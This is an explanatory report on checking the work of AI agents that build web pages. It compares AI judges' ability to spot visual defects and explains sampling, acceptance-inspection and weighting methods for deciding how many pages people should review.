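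Icons from a foreign design were the hardest faults in the main test, and frontier judges found only 5% to 19% of them. These figures overstate the problem, because when three AI judges reviewed 62 of the icons without knowing the labels, they decided by majority vote that 43 looked normal on their page. Only someone who knew the brand's own icons could have identified those 43 as wrong, and it's debatable whether a user would want them corrected. Of the 19 icons that visibly did not fit, the best frontier judge still found only 32%.

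The last row of the table shows ProofJudge, a critic that Sun and colleagues trained on 17,285 examples of faulty and clean screens. It is an open model with 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It reports a fault only when it puts the probability that the page is clean below about 1%. This cut-off prevents many false alarms. Without it, ProofJudge flags 25% of clean real screens and 58% of clean generated ones. It costs about $0.04 per 1,000 pages, compared with $4.42 for Gemini 4 Argon.

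ProofJudge had an advantage in the test because the same program generated the faults in its training data and in the test. It loses its lead on OwlEye, an older set of 600 Android screenshots, half of which have display problems. Its F1 score there is 0.72, and Argon's is 0.86. A company that wants a critic like this will probably need to train it and set its cut-off on pages like its own.

### What the false alarms cost

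The effect of an 18% false alarm rate depends on how many pages are sound. The company does not know its defect rate, so suppose that 40 of its 2,000 pages, or 2%, have a visual defect. With Argon's figures from ScreenProof, the judge flags about 15 of the 40 defective pages (38%) and 353 of the 1,960 sound ones (18%), so only about 4% of its flags are right. A reviewer who spends 3 minutes on each flagged page needs more than 18 hours to check them all, and finds at most 15 of the 40 defective pages.

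The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (recall × defect rate) ÷ (recall × defect rate + false alarm rate × (1 − defect rate))

When defects are rare, the false alarm rate matters most because it applies to the many sound pages. At a 2% defect rate, a judge with 38% recall would need a false alarm rate of about 0.8% for half of its flags to be right. All five frontier judges have far higher false alarm rates.

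Recall in ScreenProof also depends on location. The judge's box and the true box must overlap on at least half of their combined area. For the company's purposes, a judge that flags a faulty page but marks the wrong element has still sent the page to a reviewer, so recall per page may be much higher than 38%. The OwlEye test gives some idea of how much higher, because it measures only whether the judge can tell that a screen has a problem. Argon flagged 96% of the faulty screens in that test and 28% of the normal ones.

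| Judge and test | Recall | False alarm rate | Defective pages flagged | Sound pages flagged | Share of flags that are right | Hours to review the flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argon, ScreenProof | 38% | 18% | 15 | 353 | 4% | 18 |
| ProofJudge, ScreenProof | 59% | 9% | 24 | 176 | 12% | 10 |
| Argon, OwlEye | 96% | 28% | 38 | 549 | 7% | 29 |
| ProofJudge, OwlEye | 71% | 25% | 28 | 490 | 5% | 26 |

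Argon looks much more useful with the OwlEye figures, because the company would find nearly all of its defective pages in 29 hours of review, instead of the 100 hours needed to review every page. But OwlEye's faults are coarse, such as missing images, overlapping text and the word "null" where a value should be. The company's tests may already catch some of these, and pages that pass the tests probably have subtler problems on average. The company's real figures are probably between these two sets.

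The kind of defect also matters. The ScreenProof rows use recall for general faults. If all 40 defects were instead inconsistencies with the page's own style, ProofJudge would find 10 and Argon 16, so the cheaper critic, ProofJudge, would no longer be the better one.

A flag is more likely to be correct when more pages are defective. Sun and colleagues had two model judges check 64 of their generated pages for general faults, and the judges reported a fault on 11% to 14% of them, though some of those reports are probably false alarms too. If 12% of the company's pages were defective, Argon's ScreenProof rates would give 91 correct flags and 317 false ones, so 22% would be right. The company therefore needs an estimate of its own defect rate, which it can't get by counting flags, before it can tell how likely a flag is to be correct.

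A pass from the judge also lowers the chance of a defect only slightly. In the first row of the table, about 25 of the 1,632 pages that pass are defective, or 1.5%, compared with 2% of all pages before judging.

Using two judges in sequence can sharply reduce false alarms. When Sun and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol examine only the screens that ProofJudge had flagged, the share of clean generated screens flagged fell from 36% to 4%, but recall also fell from 37% to 28%. This may be a good trade for an operator short of reviewers, but it leaves more defects on pages that nobody checks.

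### Overall scores

An operator can also ask the judge for a score, like the 0-to-10 rating in *BoT-GRPO*, and send the low-scoring pages to a person. *AUV-BENCH* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such scores match professional opinion. Three professional designers rated each of 1,395 web interfaces from 1 to 5 on eight aspects, including colour, typography and layout. The researchers compared the designers' average ratings with those of 12 models.

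The seven frontier models among them agreed moderately with the designers. Their rank correlations were between 0.50 and 0.57, where 1 means the model and the designers ranked the interfaces identically and 0 means their rankings were unrelated. The models' scores were off by 0.8 to 1.25 points on average, which is a lot on a five-point scale. Scores like these can help to tell a good site from a poor one, but the company's agents presumably work from similar templates and make pages of similar quality, which the scores are much less useful for telling apart.

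Deng and colleagues also tested whether models can diagnose visual defects in interfaces. They made 660 damaged versions of interfaces, each with one or more defects of typography, layout, spacing, colour or consistency. The model received the original and the damaged version in random order. It had to pick the damaged one, name the aspects affected, and mark every damaged region without marking anything else. Claude Opus 5, which did best, picked the damaged version 91% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, but it got all three steps right in only 24.7% of cases. The other frontier models got all three right in between 0.9% and 19.4% of cases.

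The marking is strict, since one stray box makes an otherwise correct answer wrong. But the task is easier than the company's in that the model can compare the page with the original, while a judge of a new page has only the page itself. So the 91% doesn't mean that Claude Opus 5 would notice nine in ten damaged pages if it saw them alone.

In a further experiment, Deng and colleagues had two models, Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.8-Max, score the original and damaged versions separately. The overall score did not change for 83.5% and 86.4% of the pages, respectively. If the company passed every page above a certain score with these models as judges, a damaged page would nearly always get the same result as the original. Other models may respond more strongly, which an operator can easily test by damaging a few dozen good pages and checking whether the scores fall.

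A single misaligned heading hardly changes the overall impression a page makes. Two complete designs can differ in hundreds of ways, which helps explain why the models in *FigmaEval* could often pick the better one.

### Why looking harder does not help much

Visual defects escape automated checks partly because models have trouble with basic visual perception. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that are easy for people. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers put each question to 18 models six times.

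On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. Kelly and colleagues then used the six answers to estimate how often a model would get all four variants right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in all. The same five models averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. This second figure is more relevant for a judge that has to inspect 2,000 pages a week, since the company gains little if the judge misses a fault it would have noticed on another run.

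Running the judge several times on each page would solve only part of the problem. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time. If its mistakes were random, it would give 16 correct answers in a row in only about 70% of cases (0.978 to the power of 16). It did much better because its mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, which repeated runs would not fix.

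About 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception. The largest groups were misjudged positions or directions, at 31% of wrong answers, and miscounted objects, at 23%. Partly hidden or overlapping objects played a part in 16% of the failures, so an automated judge may miss a photograph covering a button. A model assigned these causes, but a second model chose the same cause in 84% of cases, so the overall breakdown is probably right.

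More thinking time helps models greatly with mathematics but has done little for vision. Kelly and colleagues ran Gemini 4 Carbon at high and low reasoning effort. At low effort, its consistent score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision questions. Paying for more reasoning in a visual judge may therefore bring very little benefit. ScreenProof also reports that, on a sample of 138 screens, higher effort took two to five times as long without clearly improving the results of either Argon or GPT-6.1 Sol.

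One result suggests that people's mistakes differ a good deal from those of models, so a person looking at the pages can catch some of what a model judge misses. People did best on the vision questions and worst on mathematics and reasoning, while the models did the reverse. People weren't especially accurate overall. A single person answered about 91% of the final benchmark's original questions correctly, fewer than the best models, even though the researchers had chosen questions that at least one model got wrong.

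### Which limits are shrinking

AI models' visual perception is improving quickly. On the vision questions in Humanity's First Exam, the consistent score rose from 73.9% for GPT-6 Astra to 90.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 30.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 62.4% for Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the judges in ScreenProof, scored 67.9%, and its successor GPT-6.2 Sol scored 81.7%. ScreenProof's five frontier judges include neither of the GPT-6.2 models, so its figures probably understate the performance an operator could get today. It is hard to say by how much, because a model that perceives images well is not necessarily good at finding defects in them.

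A model can match people on general questions about pictures and still be poor at judging whether a screen has faults. *HumanVQA* (2026) compared models with people on such questions, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did about as well as people did. It missed 28 questions that the consensus of people got right, while people missed at least 32 that it got right. Yet in ScreenProof the same model flagged 66% of the clean generated screens. A likely reason is that a model answering a question is directed to one thing, whereas a model searching for faults must decide where to look and what counts as wrong. Sun and colleagues saw a similar gap. Frontier models answered nearly every general question about design correctly and could name a defect marked with a red box in 41 to 59 of 70 cases, but they did much worse when nothing on the screen was marked.

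Giving the judge the page's code as well as the screenshot might also help. In one of Sun and colleagues' experiments, GPT-6.1 Sol received both, with an instruction to fix whatever did not match the rest of the page. It repaired 95% of 85 faults in corners, colours or surfaces, whereas it had found only about half of such faults from screenshots alone. A sharp corner that is hard to see in a picture appears in the code as a number that differs from those beside it. However, the faults were artificial, and a change that a program has made to one element may stand out in the code more than a natural fault would. The model also altered 12% of the 40 clean pages, so the company could not run it unsupervised on all 2,000.

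Other failures would remain even if a judge saw perfectly, because the judge has no standard to apply. The icons that looked normal on their page, for example, broke only a particular brand's conventions. Sun and colleagues asked models written questions about such conventions, and the models did better on brands that had published more about them. Frontier models correctly answered 91% to 99% of the questions about Google's well-documented Material 3 Expressive, but only 14% to 32% of those about Honor's MagicOS 11. The company's own house style is presumably less public than either, so until someone writes it down, a better model will only be better at guessing it.

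A written style guide also lets automated checks cover some matters of taste, for example by setting a limit of two accent colours. Whether a page looks crowded or dated will remain a matter of opinion even if the models improve, and professional designers often disagree about it. The company has to decide whose opinion counts on those questions, and that person has to look at some of the pages.

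## How many outputs to inspect

How many pages that person should look at depends on what the company wants to find out. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), which uses a model judge's scores to reduce the number of human reviews, reports that no widely adopted method exists for deciding how many are needed. Manufacturers faced the same problem a century ago, and their methods carry over fairly well. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) argued that nobody can answer the question "How Much Inspection?" before defining what the inspection should accomplish. Someone must inspect every piece if every piece has to meet the requirements, but a sample will do if it is enough to be reasonably certain that quality is good.

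The company might have any of these purposes, and each calls for a different sample:

| Purpose | What the company must choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a problem | The defect rate it wants to notice, and how reliably | 149 pages for a 95% chance of seeing a defect when 2% of pages have one |
| Estimate the defect rate | How wide a margin of error it can accept | About 750 pages, over several weeks, for 2% give or take one percentage point |
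| Decide whether to release a batch | How often it is willing to pass a bad batch or hold up a good one | 50 pages, releasing the batch if at most one is defective |

These figures hold only if the reviewer notices every defect and a random number generator picks the pages, so that each page is equally likely to be chosen.

### The chance of seeing a defect

Let p be the defect rate. A page picked at random is sound with probability 1 − p, so n pages are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one defective page is therefore

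1 − (1 − p)^n

If 40 of the company's 2,000 pages (2%) are defective and a reviewer opens 20 pages each week, the chance of opening at least one defective page is only 33%. The reviewer would find nothing wrong in about two weeks out of three.

To get the sample size for a chosen chance C of seeing a defect, set (1 − p)^n equal to 1 − C and solve for n:

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

A common target is a 95% chance that the sample includes at least one defective page. If 2% of pages are defective, the required sample is ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.98) = 148.3, which rounds up to 149 pages. A 99% chance requires 228 pages.

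Reviewers also miss defects on pages they have opened. Inspectors who check shipments of fruit and timber for pests have the same problem, and the International Plant Protection Convention's sampling standard, *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), warns them not to assume that they detect every pest. If the reviewer's recall is r, the probability of finding a defect on a random page is p × r, and this product replaces p in the formula. With a 2% defect rate and 70% recall, that probability is 1.4%, and the number of pages to inspect rises from 149 to 213.

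| Defect rate | Pages for a 95% chance, perfect recall | Pages for a 95% chance, 70% recall | Review time at 70% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 85 | 4 hours |
| 2% | 149 | 213 | 11 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 427 | 21 hours |
| 0.5% | 598 | 855 | 43 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,279 | 214 hours |

To notice a defect rate half as high, the company has to inspect roughly twice as many pages. The last row requires more pages than the agents make in a week, so the company would have to combine several weeks of results to notice a rate that low.

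The correction assumes the reviewer has the same 70% chance of finding every kind of defect. A reviewer who finds nearly every covered button but never notices touching letters may still average 70%, yet will miss the touching letters however many pages they inspect. The company therefore needs to measure recall separately for each kind of defect it cares about, which it can do by planting known defects among the pages.

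### What the result of a sample proves

If the reviewer inspects 150 pages and finds no defects, the defect rate could still be well above zero. At a rate of 2%, about one sample in twenty would contain no defects by chance, and at lower rates such samples would be more common.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended a shortcut for surgeons who had not yet seen a certain complication. After n operations without one, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/n, as long as n is above 30. This is called the rule of three. It follows from the detection formula, because the limit is the risk p at which the probability of a clean sample is 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

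For 150 clean pages the limit is 3/150, or 2%, so as many as 40 of the 2,000 pages could be defective. Dividing by a recall of 70% raises the limit to 2.9%, or 57 pages. The probability that the rate is below the limit also depends on what the company knew beforehand, for example from earlier samples of the same agents' work, so it is not necessarily 95%.

A clean sample cannot prove that a batch has no defects. The IPPC states this about pests, and *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) makes the same point about critical failures in tests of language models. A manager who reads "150 pages checked, no problems found" in a weekly report should see the 2% limit next to it.

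If the reviewer finds 3 defective pages among the 150, the best estimate of the rate of findable defects is 2%, but an exact interval shows how rough this estimate is. The upper end of a 95% interval is the rate at which 3 or fewer defective pages would turn up only 2.5% of the time, and the lower end is the rate at which 3 or more would turn up only 2.5% of the time. For 3 in 150, the interval runs from about 0.4% to 5.7%. In a week's output that is anything from 8 to 115 pages, and after the correction for 70% recall, from 12 to 164. (The rule of three puts the whole 5% on the upper side, since a rate can't be below zero. An interval that split it evenly would reach 2.4% for a clean sample of 150.)

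This is why estimation needs a larger sample. For a margin of error m, the usual approximation is

n ≈ 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

With a defect rate p of 2% and a margin of error m of one percentage point, the sample size n is about 750. At 150 pages a week, the company could reach that number in five weeks. If the reviewer found 15 defective pages among them, the confidence interval would be about 1.1% to 3.3%. Halving the margin takes four times as many pages, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

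### Samples hardly grow with volume, but escaped defects do

The detection formula doesn't contain the size of the batch. Batch size matters a little when the sample is a sizeable part of the batch, because each sound page that the reviewer sets aside makes a defect among the remaining pages slightly more likely. The IPPC's tables include this effect, and they show how small it is for a 95% chance of seeing a defect at a 2% rate:

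| Pages in the batch | Pages to inspect | Defective pages at a 2% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 138 | 20 |
| 2,000 | 143 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 148 | 200 |
| 100,000 | 149 | 2,000 |

An operator whose agents work faster every month can notice the same defect rate with little extra inspection, but the total cost of defects grows with output. If the company went from 2,000 to 100,000 pages a week, it could notice a 2% defect rate by inspecting six more pages. But the number of defective pages would grow from 40 to 2,000 a week, and at $100 each, their weekly cost would grow from $4,000 to $200,000.

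Many operators instead inspect a fixed percentage. Some teams interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), for example, randomly sample a percentage of the outputs that their model judge scored with high confidence. With a fixed percentage, the chance of noticing a given defect rate varies widely with the size of the batch. The IPPC calculates that when 10% of a shipment is infested and inspectors open 2% of it, their chance of finding a pest is 35% for a shipment of 200 units, 88% for 1,000 and 99.8% for 3,000. A sample of 27 to 29 units would give a 95% chance in all three cases.

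Inspecting a fixed percentage of pages makes sense when the company wants to limit the number of defective pages. Suppose it wants a 95% chance of finding at least one defective page whenever there are 40, regardless of batch size. It has to inspect 143 pages in a batch of 2,000. In a batch of 20,000, 40 pages are only 0.2% of the total, and it has to inspect about 1,440. Both samples are about 7% of the batch. The IPPC likewise suggests that inspectors who want to limit the number of infested units, not just their share, should aim to detect a lower infestation rate in larger shipments. An operator should choose deliberately between limiting the number of defective pages and limiting their share, since harm to users usually depends on how many defective pages they encounter.

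### Deciding whether to release a batch

Often the company only has to decide on Friday whether the week's pages can go live, and does not need to know the defect rate. Statisticians call the method for making this decision acceptance sampling. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed much of it at Bell Laboratories, and the US military applied it to bullets in the Second World War. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* explains that testing every bullet would have left none to ship, but shipping them untested could have been disastrous on the battlefield. *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982) describes the history of the widely known standard that developed from the wartime plans.

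The simplest plan has two numbers, a sample size and an acceptance number, which is the maximum number of defective pieces the sample may contain. If the sample contains no more than that, the inspector accepts the batch, or "lot". If it contains more, someone inspects the rest of the lot and corrects or replaces every defective piece. Dodge and Romig designed their plans to protect the buyer, who names a defect rate that would make a lot unsatisfactory and the largest acceptable chance that such a lot is accepted. Dodge and Romig called this chance the consumer's risk and usually set it at 10%.

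Many pairs of numbers give the buyer the same protection, so the choice between them depends on the total work. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, gave an example for lots of 1,000 pieces. The buyer wants no more than a 10% chance of accepting a lot with 3% defective, and the factory's normal defect rate is 0.45%. Here are four of their seven options:

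| Pieces in the sample | Defective pieces allowed | Normal lots that fail and need full inspection | Average pieces inspected per lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 28.7% | 340 |
| 125 | 1 | 10.9% | 220 |
| 170 | 2 | 4.2% | 205 |
| 250 | 4 | 0.6% | 255 |

The plan that allows no defects has the smallest sample but creates the most work, because more than a quarter of ordinary lots fail it. An operator who adopts a "zero defects in the sample" rule may well be creating this extra work.

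Consider a plan for the web pages. The reviewer inspects 50 of the week's 2,000 pages, which takes two and a half hours, and the company releases the batch if at most one is defective. The binomial formula in NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* gives the chance that a batch passes, which is the chance of finding no defective pages plus the chance of finding exactly one:

(1 − p)^50 + 50 × p × (1 − p)^49

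At a 1% defect rate, this is 0.605 + 0.306, or about 91%. For the other columns below, we replace p with p × 0.7 and assume that a reviewer inspects all 1,950 remaining pages whenever a batch fails.

| Defect rate | Batches that pass, perfect recall | Batches that pass, 70% recall | Average pages inspected a week, 70% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 95% | 144 |
| 2% | 74% | 84% | 352 |
| 5% | 28% | 47% | 1,076 |
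| 10% | 3% | 13% | 1,753 |

This plan stops most very bad batches and lets most ordinary ones through. A batch with 40 defective pages (2%) passes about three times in four even if the reviewer misses nothing, so the plan would not suit a company that considers 2% unacceptable. A reviewer with 70% recall passes nearly half the batches with a 5% defect rate, compared with 28% for a perfect reviewer. Operators who copy a plan from an industrial table are relying on the perfect-recall column, because Dodge and Romig assumed that inspectors never overlook a defect.

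If the reviewer catches every defect, this plan also keeps the long-run share of released pages that are defective below about 1.6%, however badly the agents perform. When the defect rate is low, few defective pages go out. When it is high, most batches fail and full inspection removes their defects, so the worst average result is somewhere in between. With 70% recall, this limit no longer holds. If the agents' defect rate were 10%, about 3.9% of the released pages would be defective, and at 20% about 6%, because even full inspection would miss three in ten defects.

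A passed batch is also not evidence that its defect rate is low. Dodge and Romig stressed that their plans use the number of defects to choose an action, not to estimate quality. The company can still estimate the rate from its saved weekly counts, as long as it includes the batches that failed.

The company must also set the sampling rules before it inspects any pages. Under the IPPC's standard, inspectors may not repeat a correctly drawn sample in the hope of a different result. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, a batch with a 5% defect rate passes the 50-page plan 28% of the time. That rises to 48% if the company draws a second sample whenever the first one fails. Dodge and Romig designed plans with a second sample, but these set a limit in advance on the total defects in both samples.

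### When full inspection is worth its cost

Acceptance sampling starts from a defect rate that someone has declared unacceptable, whereas W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who advised manufacturers on quality, started from costs. According to SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), his rule compares the average defect rate with the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of letting a defective one through. Inspecting every part is cheapest if the defect rate is above this ratio, and inspecting none is cheapest if it is below.

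One of Deming's examples is a television manufacturer that tested every integrated circuit it bought. A test cost $0.30 and repairing a television with a bad circuit cost $30, so the break-even rate was 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were bad, so the manufacturer was losing about 30 cents on each circuit it tested, or $17.76 on a television with 60 circuits. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25, and a mistake found later cost $500 to correct, so the break-even rate was 0.05%. Since 0.1% of transactions contained a mistake, the cheapest option was to check them all.

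For the company's web pages, a review costs $3 and an escaped defect costs $100, so the break-even rate is 3% if the reviewer finds every defect. If the reviewer finds only 70% of defects, inspecting a defective page saves $70 on average, and the break-even rate rises to 3 ÷ 70, or 4.3%. If 2% of pages were defective, full inspection would cost $6,000 a week and prevent $2,800 of damage. If 10% were defective, it would prevent $14,000 of damage for the same cost.

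The company can make this decision without knowing the reviewer's recall, because inspection pays for itself whenever the reviewer finds defects on more than 3% of the pages inspected. Finding defects on 3 of 150 pages isn't enough to decide, since the interval of 0.4% to 5.7% includes 3%. Finding them on 15 of 750 isn't enough either. If the reviewer had found defects on 30 of 1,500 pages after ten weeks, the interval would be about 1.4% to 2.8%, and the company could stop considering full inspection. A mistake near the break-even point costs little. If the true rate of findable defects were 3.5%, inspecting nothing would cost the company only $1,000 a week more than inspecting everything.

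The $100 is an average, and the cost can vary widely between defects. If a covered "Order" button loses $1,000 in sales, then at 70% recall, that defect alone would justify inspecting every page once it appeared on about 0.4% of them. A slightly dull colour scheme might never justify inspecting every page.

Deming's rule recommends inspecting everything or nothing, with no apparent place for spot checks, because it assumes a stable process. If every page independently has the same known chance of a defect, finding no defects in 50 pages gives the company no information about the other 1,950, and checking a sample can only remove the few defects in it. But the company can't know that the process is stable without looking at its output. SPC for Excel warns that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process is under control. Papadakis, a specialist in inspection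 technology who applied the rule to several manufacturing cases, called continuous monitoring a critical assumption. Deming hoped that improvements to the process would make full inspection unnecessary, but in several of Papadakis's cases it remained necessary indefinitely.

When the defect rate varies a lot from week to week, a sampling plan can beat both of Deming's options. Suppose that 1% of pages are defective in nine weeks out of ten, and 20% in the tenth because something has gone wrong. The average is 2.9%, so the rule recommends no inspection. Here is the average weekly cost of review and escaped defects together, at 70% recall:

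| Policy | Average cost per week |
|---|---|
| Inspect nothing | $5,800 |
| Inspect everything | $7,740 |
| Inspect 50 pages, and the rest if more than one is defective | $3,900 |

The sample costs $150 and almost always identifies the bad week, which is most of its value. In a good week the 50 pages contain half a defective page on average, so the reviewer directly prevents only about $35 of damage. An agent's defect rate probably jumps like this more often than a factory's, since one edit to a prompt can affect every page made afterwards.

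### When a sample is worth less than its size

Agents often make many pages from one template or one prompt, and a fault in the template appears on all of them. Suppose the company's agents use 200 templates to make ten pages each, and four templates put the photograph over the "Order" button. Then 40 pages are defective, the familiar 2%. A reviewer who never misses a covered button inspects 150 pages. The chance of seeing at least one of the defective pages depends heavily on how the reviewer chose them:

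| How the reviewer chooses 150 pages | Chance of seeing the fault |
|---|---|
| All ten pages from each of 15 random templates | 27% |
| 150 pages at random from all 2,000 | 96% |
| One page from each of 150 random templates | 99.6% |

The reviewer who works through whole templates has in effect inspected 15 things, because the other nine pages from a template only repeat what the first one showed. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains the standard way to measure this loss, the design effect:

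design effect ≈ 1 + ρ × (B − 1)

B is the number of sampled pages per template. The correlation ρ is the share of the variation that lies between templates. It is 1 if each template's pages are either all sound or all defective, and 0 if the template makes no difference. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the number of independent pages that would be equally informative. With ρ at 1 and ten pages per template, the design effect is 10, so the 150 pages are as informative as 15 independent ones. With ρ at 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, and they are as informative as about 40.

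AI models' errors can cluster strongly. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated 6,690 questions about industrial maintenance from 118 rules written by experts. When they accounted for the similarity of answers to questions from the same rule, the full set was worth only about 130 independent questions. This is an extreme case, with more than 50 questions per rule. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) also uses the number of approximately independent trials to calculate what a clean safety test can establish, so near-copies of one test item would add little evidence.

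A random sample from all 2,000 pages avoids the problem for that batch. Its 96% holds however the defects cluster, because each defective page is as likely to be in the sample as any other page. The clustering matters again when the company uses the sample to predict next week's pages, which may come from different templates. The prediction then depends on how many templates the sample covered. No formula can make up for covering very few, because two templates that happen to be sound can't show how much the other 198 vary. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that the usual corrections understate the uncertainty when a benchmark draws on only a handful of sources, and that they still rely on the sources already in the sample.

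Results also lose their value when the process changes. Dodge and Romig wanted each lot to contain only pieces made under the same essential conditions, and the IPPC separates shipments by origin, grower and treatment for the same reason. For an agent, the conditions include the model, the prompt, the templates and the tools. If the company inspected 600 pages over four weeks and found no defects, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its defect rate at 0.5%. If it then switched to a new model, the count would restart at zero because those pages came from an agent it no longer uses. The old results may still suggest what to expect, but a newer model can be better on average and worse at a particular task. The company should record which model and prompt made each page. Soon after any change, it should inspect a fresh sample of at least 149 pages if it wants to notice a 2% defect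 rate, or 213 with its current reviewer.

Random sampling is weak against faults that are very rare or deliberately hidden. A reviewer would have to inspect about 30,000 pages to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one page in 10,000, and may open a page with a well-hidden fault and still pass it.

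## Which outputs to inspect and how to use automated scores

A reviewer who opens the most suspicious pages first will usually find more defects per hour than one who opens pages at random. But suspicious pages are a poor guide to the rest, so the company has to decide what it wants from each part of its sample. It can choose pages in three ways:

| Method | How the company would do it | Strength | Weakness |
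|---|---|---|---|
| At random | A random number generator picks from all 2,000 pages | Gives a fair picture of the whole batch, including faults nobody expected | Most of the reviewer's time goes to sound pages |
| At random within groups (strata) | Divide the pages by template, page type or judge score, then pick at random from each group | Gives a fair picture and covers every group | Needs weights if some groups are sampled more heavily |
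| By risk | Open the pages that the judge scores lowest | Finds more defects per hour, if the scores are any good | Reveals little about the pages with good scores |

### What flagged pages can't show

Suppose again that 40 of the 2,000 pages have a visual defect, and that the judge has Gemini 4 Argon's error rates on the ScreenProof benchmark. The judge flags 368 pages, 15 of which are defective. A reviewer who inspects all 368 and misses nothing finds those 15 but learns nothing about the other 1,632 pages.

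*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds for what a review of only the flagged outputs can establish. The outputs that nobody inspected could all be sound or all be defective, so the company has between 15 and 1,647 defective pages, or 0.8% to 82%. The upper figure is implausible, but the flagged pages provide no evidence against it. A small random sample of the passed pages narrows the range considerably. If the reviewer spends five more hours checking 100 of them and finds no defects, the rule of three puts the upper limit for the passed pages at 3%, or 49 pages, which makes the total between 15 and 64.

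The US tax authority, the IRS, faces the same problem and runs two kinds of audit, described in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022). Each year it audits a stratified random sample of about 15,000 tax returns to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to discover new kinds of underpayment. It also audits returns with high risk scores to collect money. It leaves these targeted audits out of its estimate of unpaid tax and trains the risk model on the random ones. A model trained only on returns that an earlier model flagged would have little chance to learn about the kinds of underpayment that the earlier model missed.

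Henderson and colleagues used past audits to simulate a system that always picked the tax returns with the highest predicted underpayment, then estimated total underpayment from its own predictions. The estimates were substantially biased. Adding even a little random selection greatly reduced the bias but was not guaranteed to eliminate it.

User complaints can also flag outputs to inspect, but they may miss problems. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Pinterest, the share of views that went to rule-breaking posts correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Some users don't report content they were looking for. The company's customers may likewise leave a page with a broken "Order" button without reporting it.

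### Weighting a sample that favours suspicious pages

A sample can favour suspicious pages and still give a fair estimate, if the company knows each page's chance of selection. Suppose another judge flags 400 of the 2,000 pages. The reviewer inspects 100 flagged pages and 50 passed ones, picked at random within each group, and finds 8 defective pages among the flagged and 1 among the passed. Nine out of 150 is 6%, which is too high for the whole batch because two-thirds of the sample came from the flagged fifth of the pages. The correction is to count each defective page as many times as there are pages it stands for:

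estimated defective pages = sum of 1 ÷ (chance of selection) over the defective pages found

A flagged page had a 1 in 4 chance of selection, so each one selected stands for 4 pages. A passed page had a 1 in 32 chance, so each one selected stands for 32. The estimate is 8 × 4 + 1 × 32 = 64 pages, or 3.2%.

Half of that estimate comes from one page. If the reviewer had found no defects among the passed pages, the estimate would have been 1.6%, and with two it would have been 4.8%. Weighting makes the estimate right on average, but very uneven weights make it vary a lot from sample to sample. Weighting also can't account for pages that had no chance of selection, so it can't correct a review of flagged pages alone.

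Pinterest has used weighted samples of posts daily for over a year. A post's chance of selection depends on its views multiplied by a risk score, and a small constant added to the score gives every post some chance of being selected. A model labels the sampled posts, and people check some of its labels. In three policy areas, using risk scores made the share of rule-breaking posts in the sample 6 to 11 times as high as selecting by views alone.

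An operator can favor high-risk outputs too heavily when sampling. In Dobi and colleagues' simulation with 10,000 sampled posts, using the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power, which concentrates the sample on the riskiest posts, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. When they made the risk score less accurate, the interval widened by up to 63%, but the weights kept the estimate right on average.

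### Sampling within groups

The company can benefit somewhat from the judge's scores without using weights. It sorts the 2,000 pages by score, splits the list into five groups of 400, and picks 30 pages at random from each. Every page then has the same 7.5% chance of selection, so the reviewer can just count defects. The sample also can't contain too many high-scoring or low-scoring pages by chance.

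Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, recommend this as the starting procedure. They took datasets that people had labelled in full, hid the labels, and compared ways of estimating the overall average from a sample of the labels. On the datasets where people had compared two AI responses, sampling without score groups gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher than sampling from ten score groups in proportion to their size.

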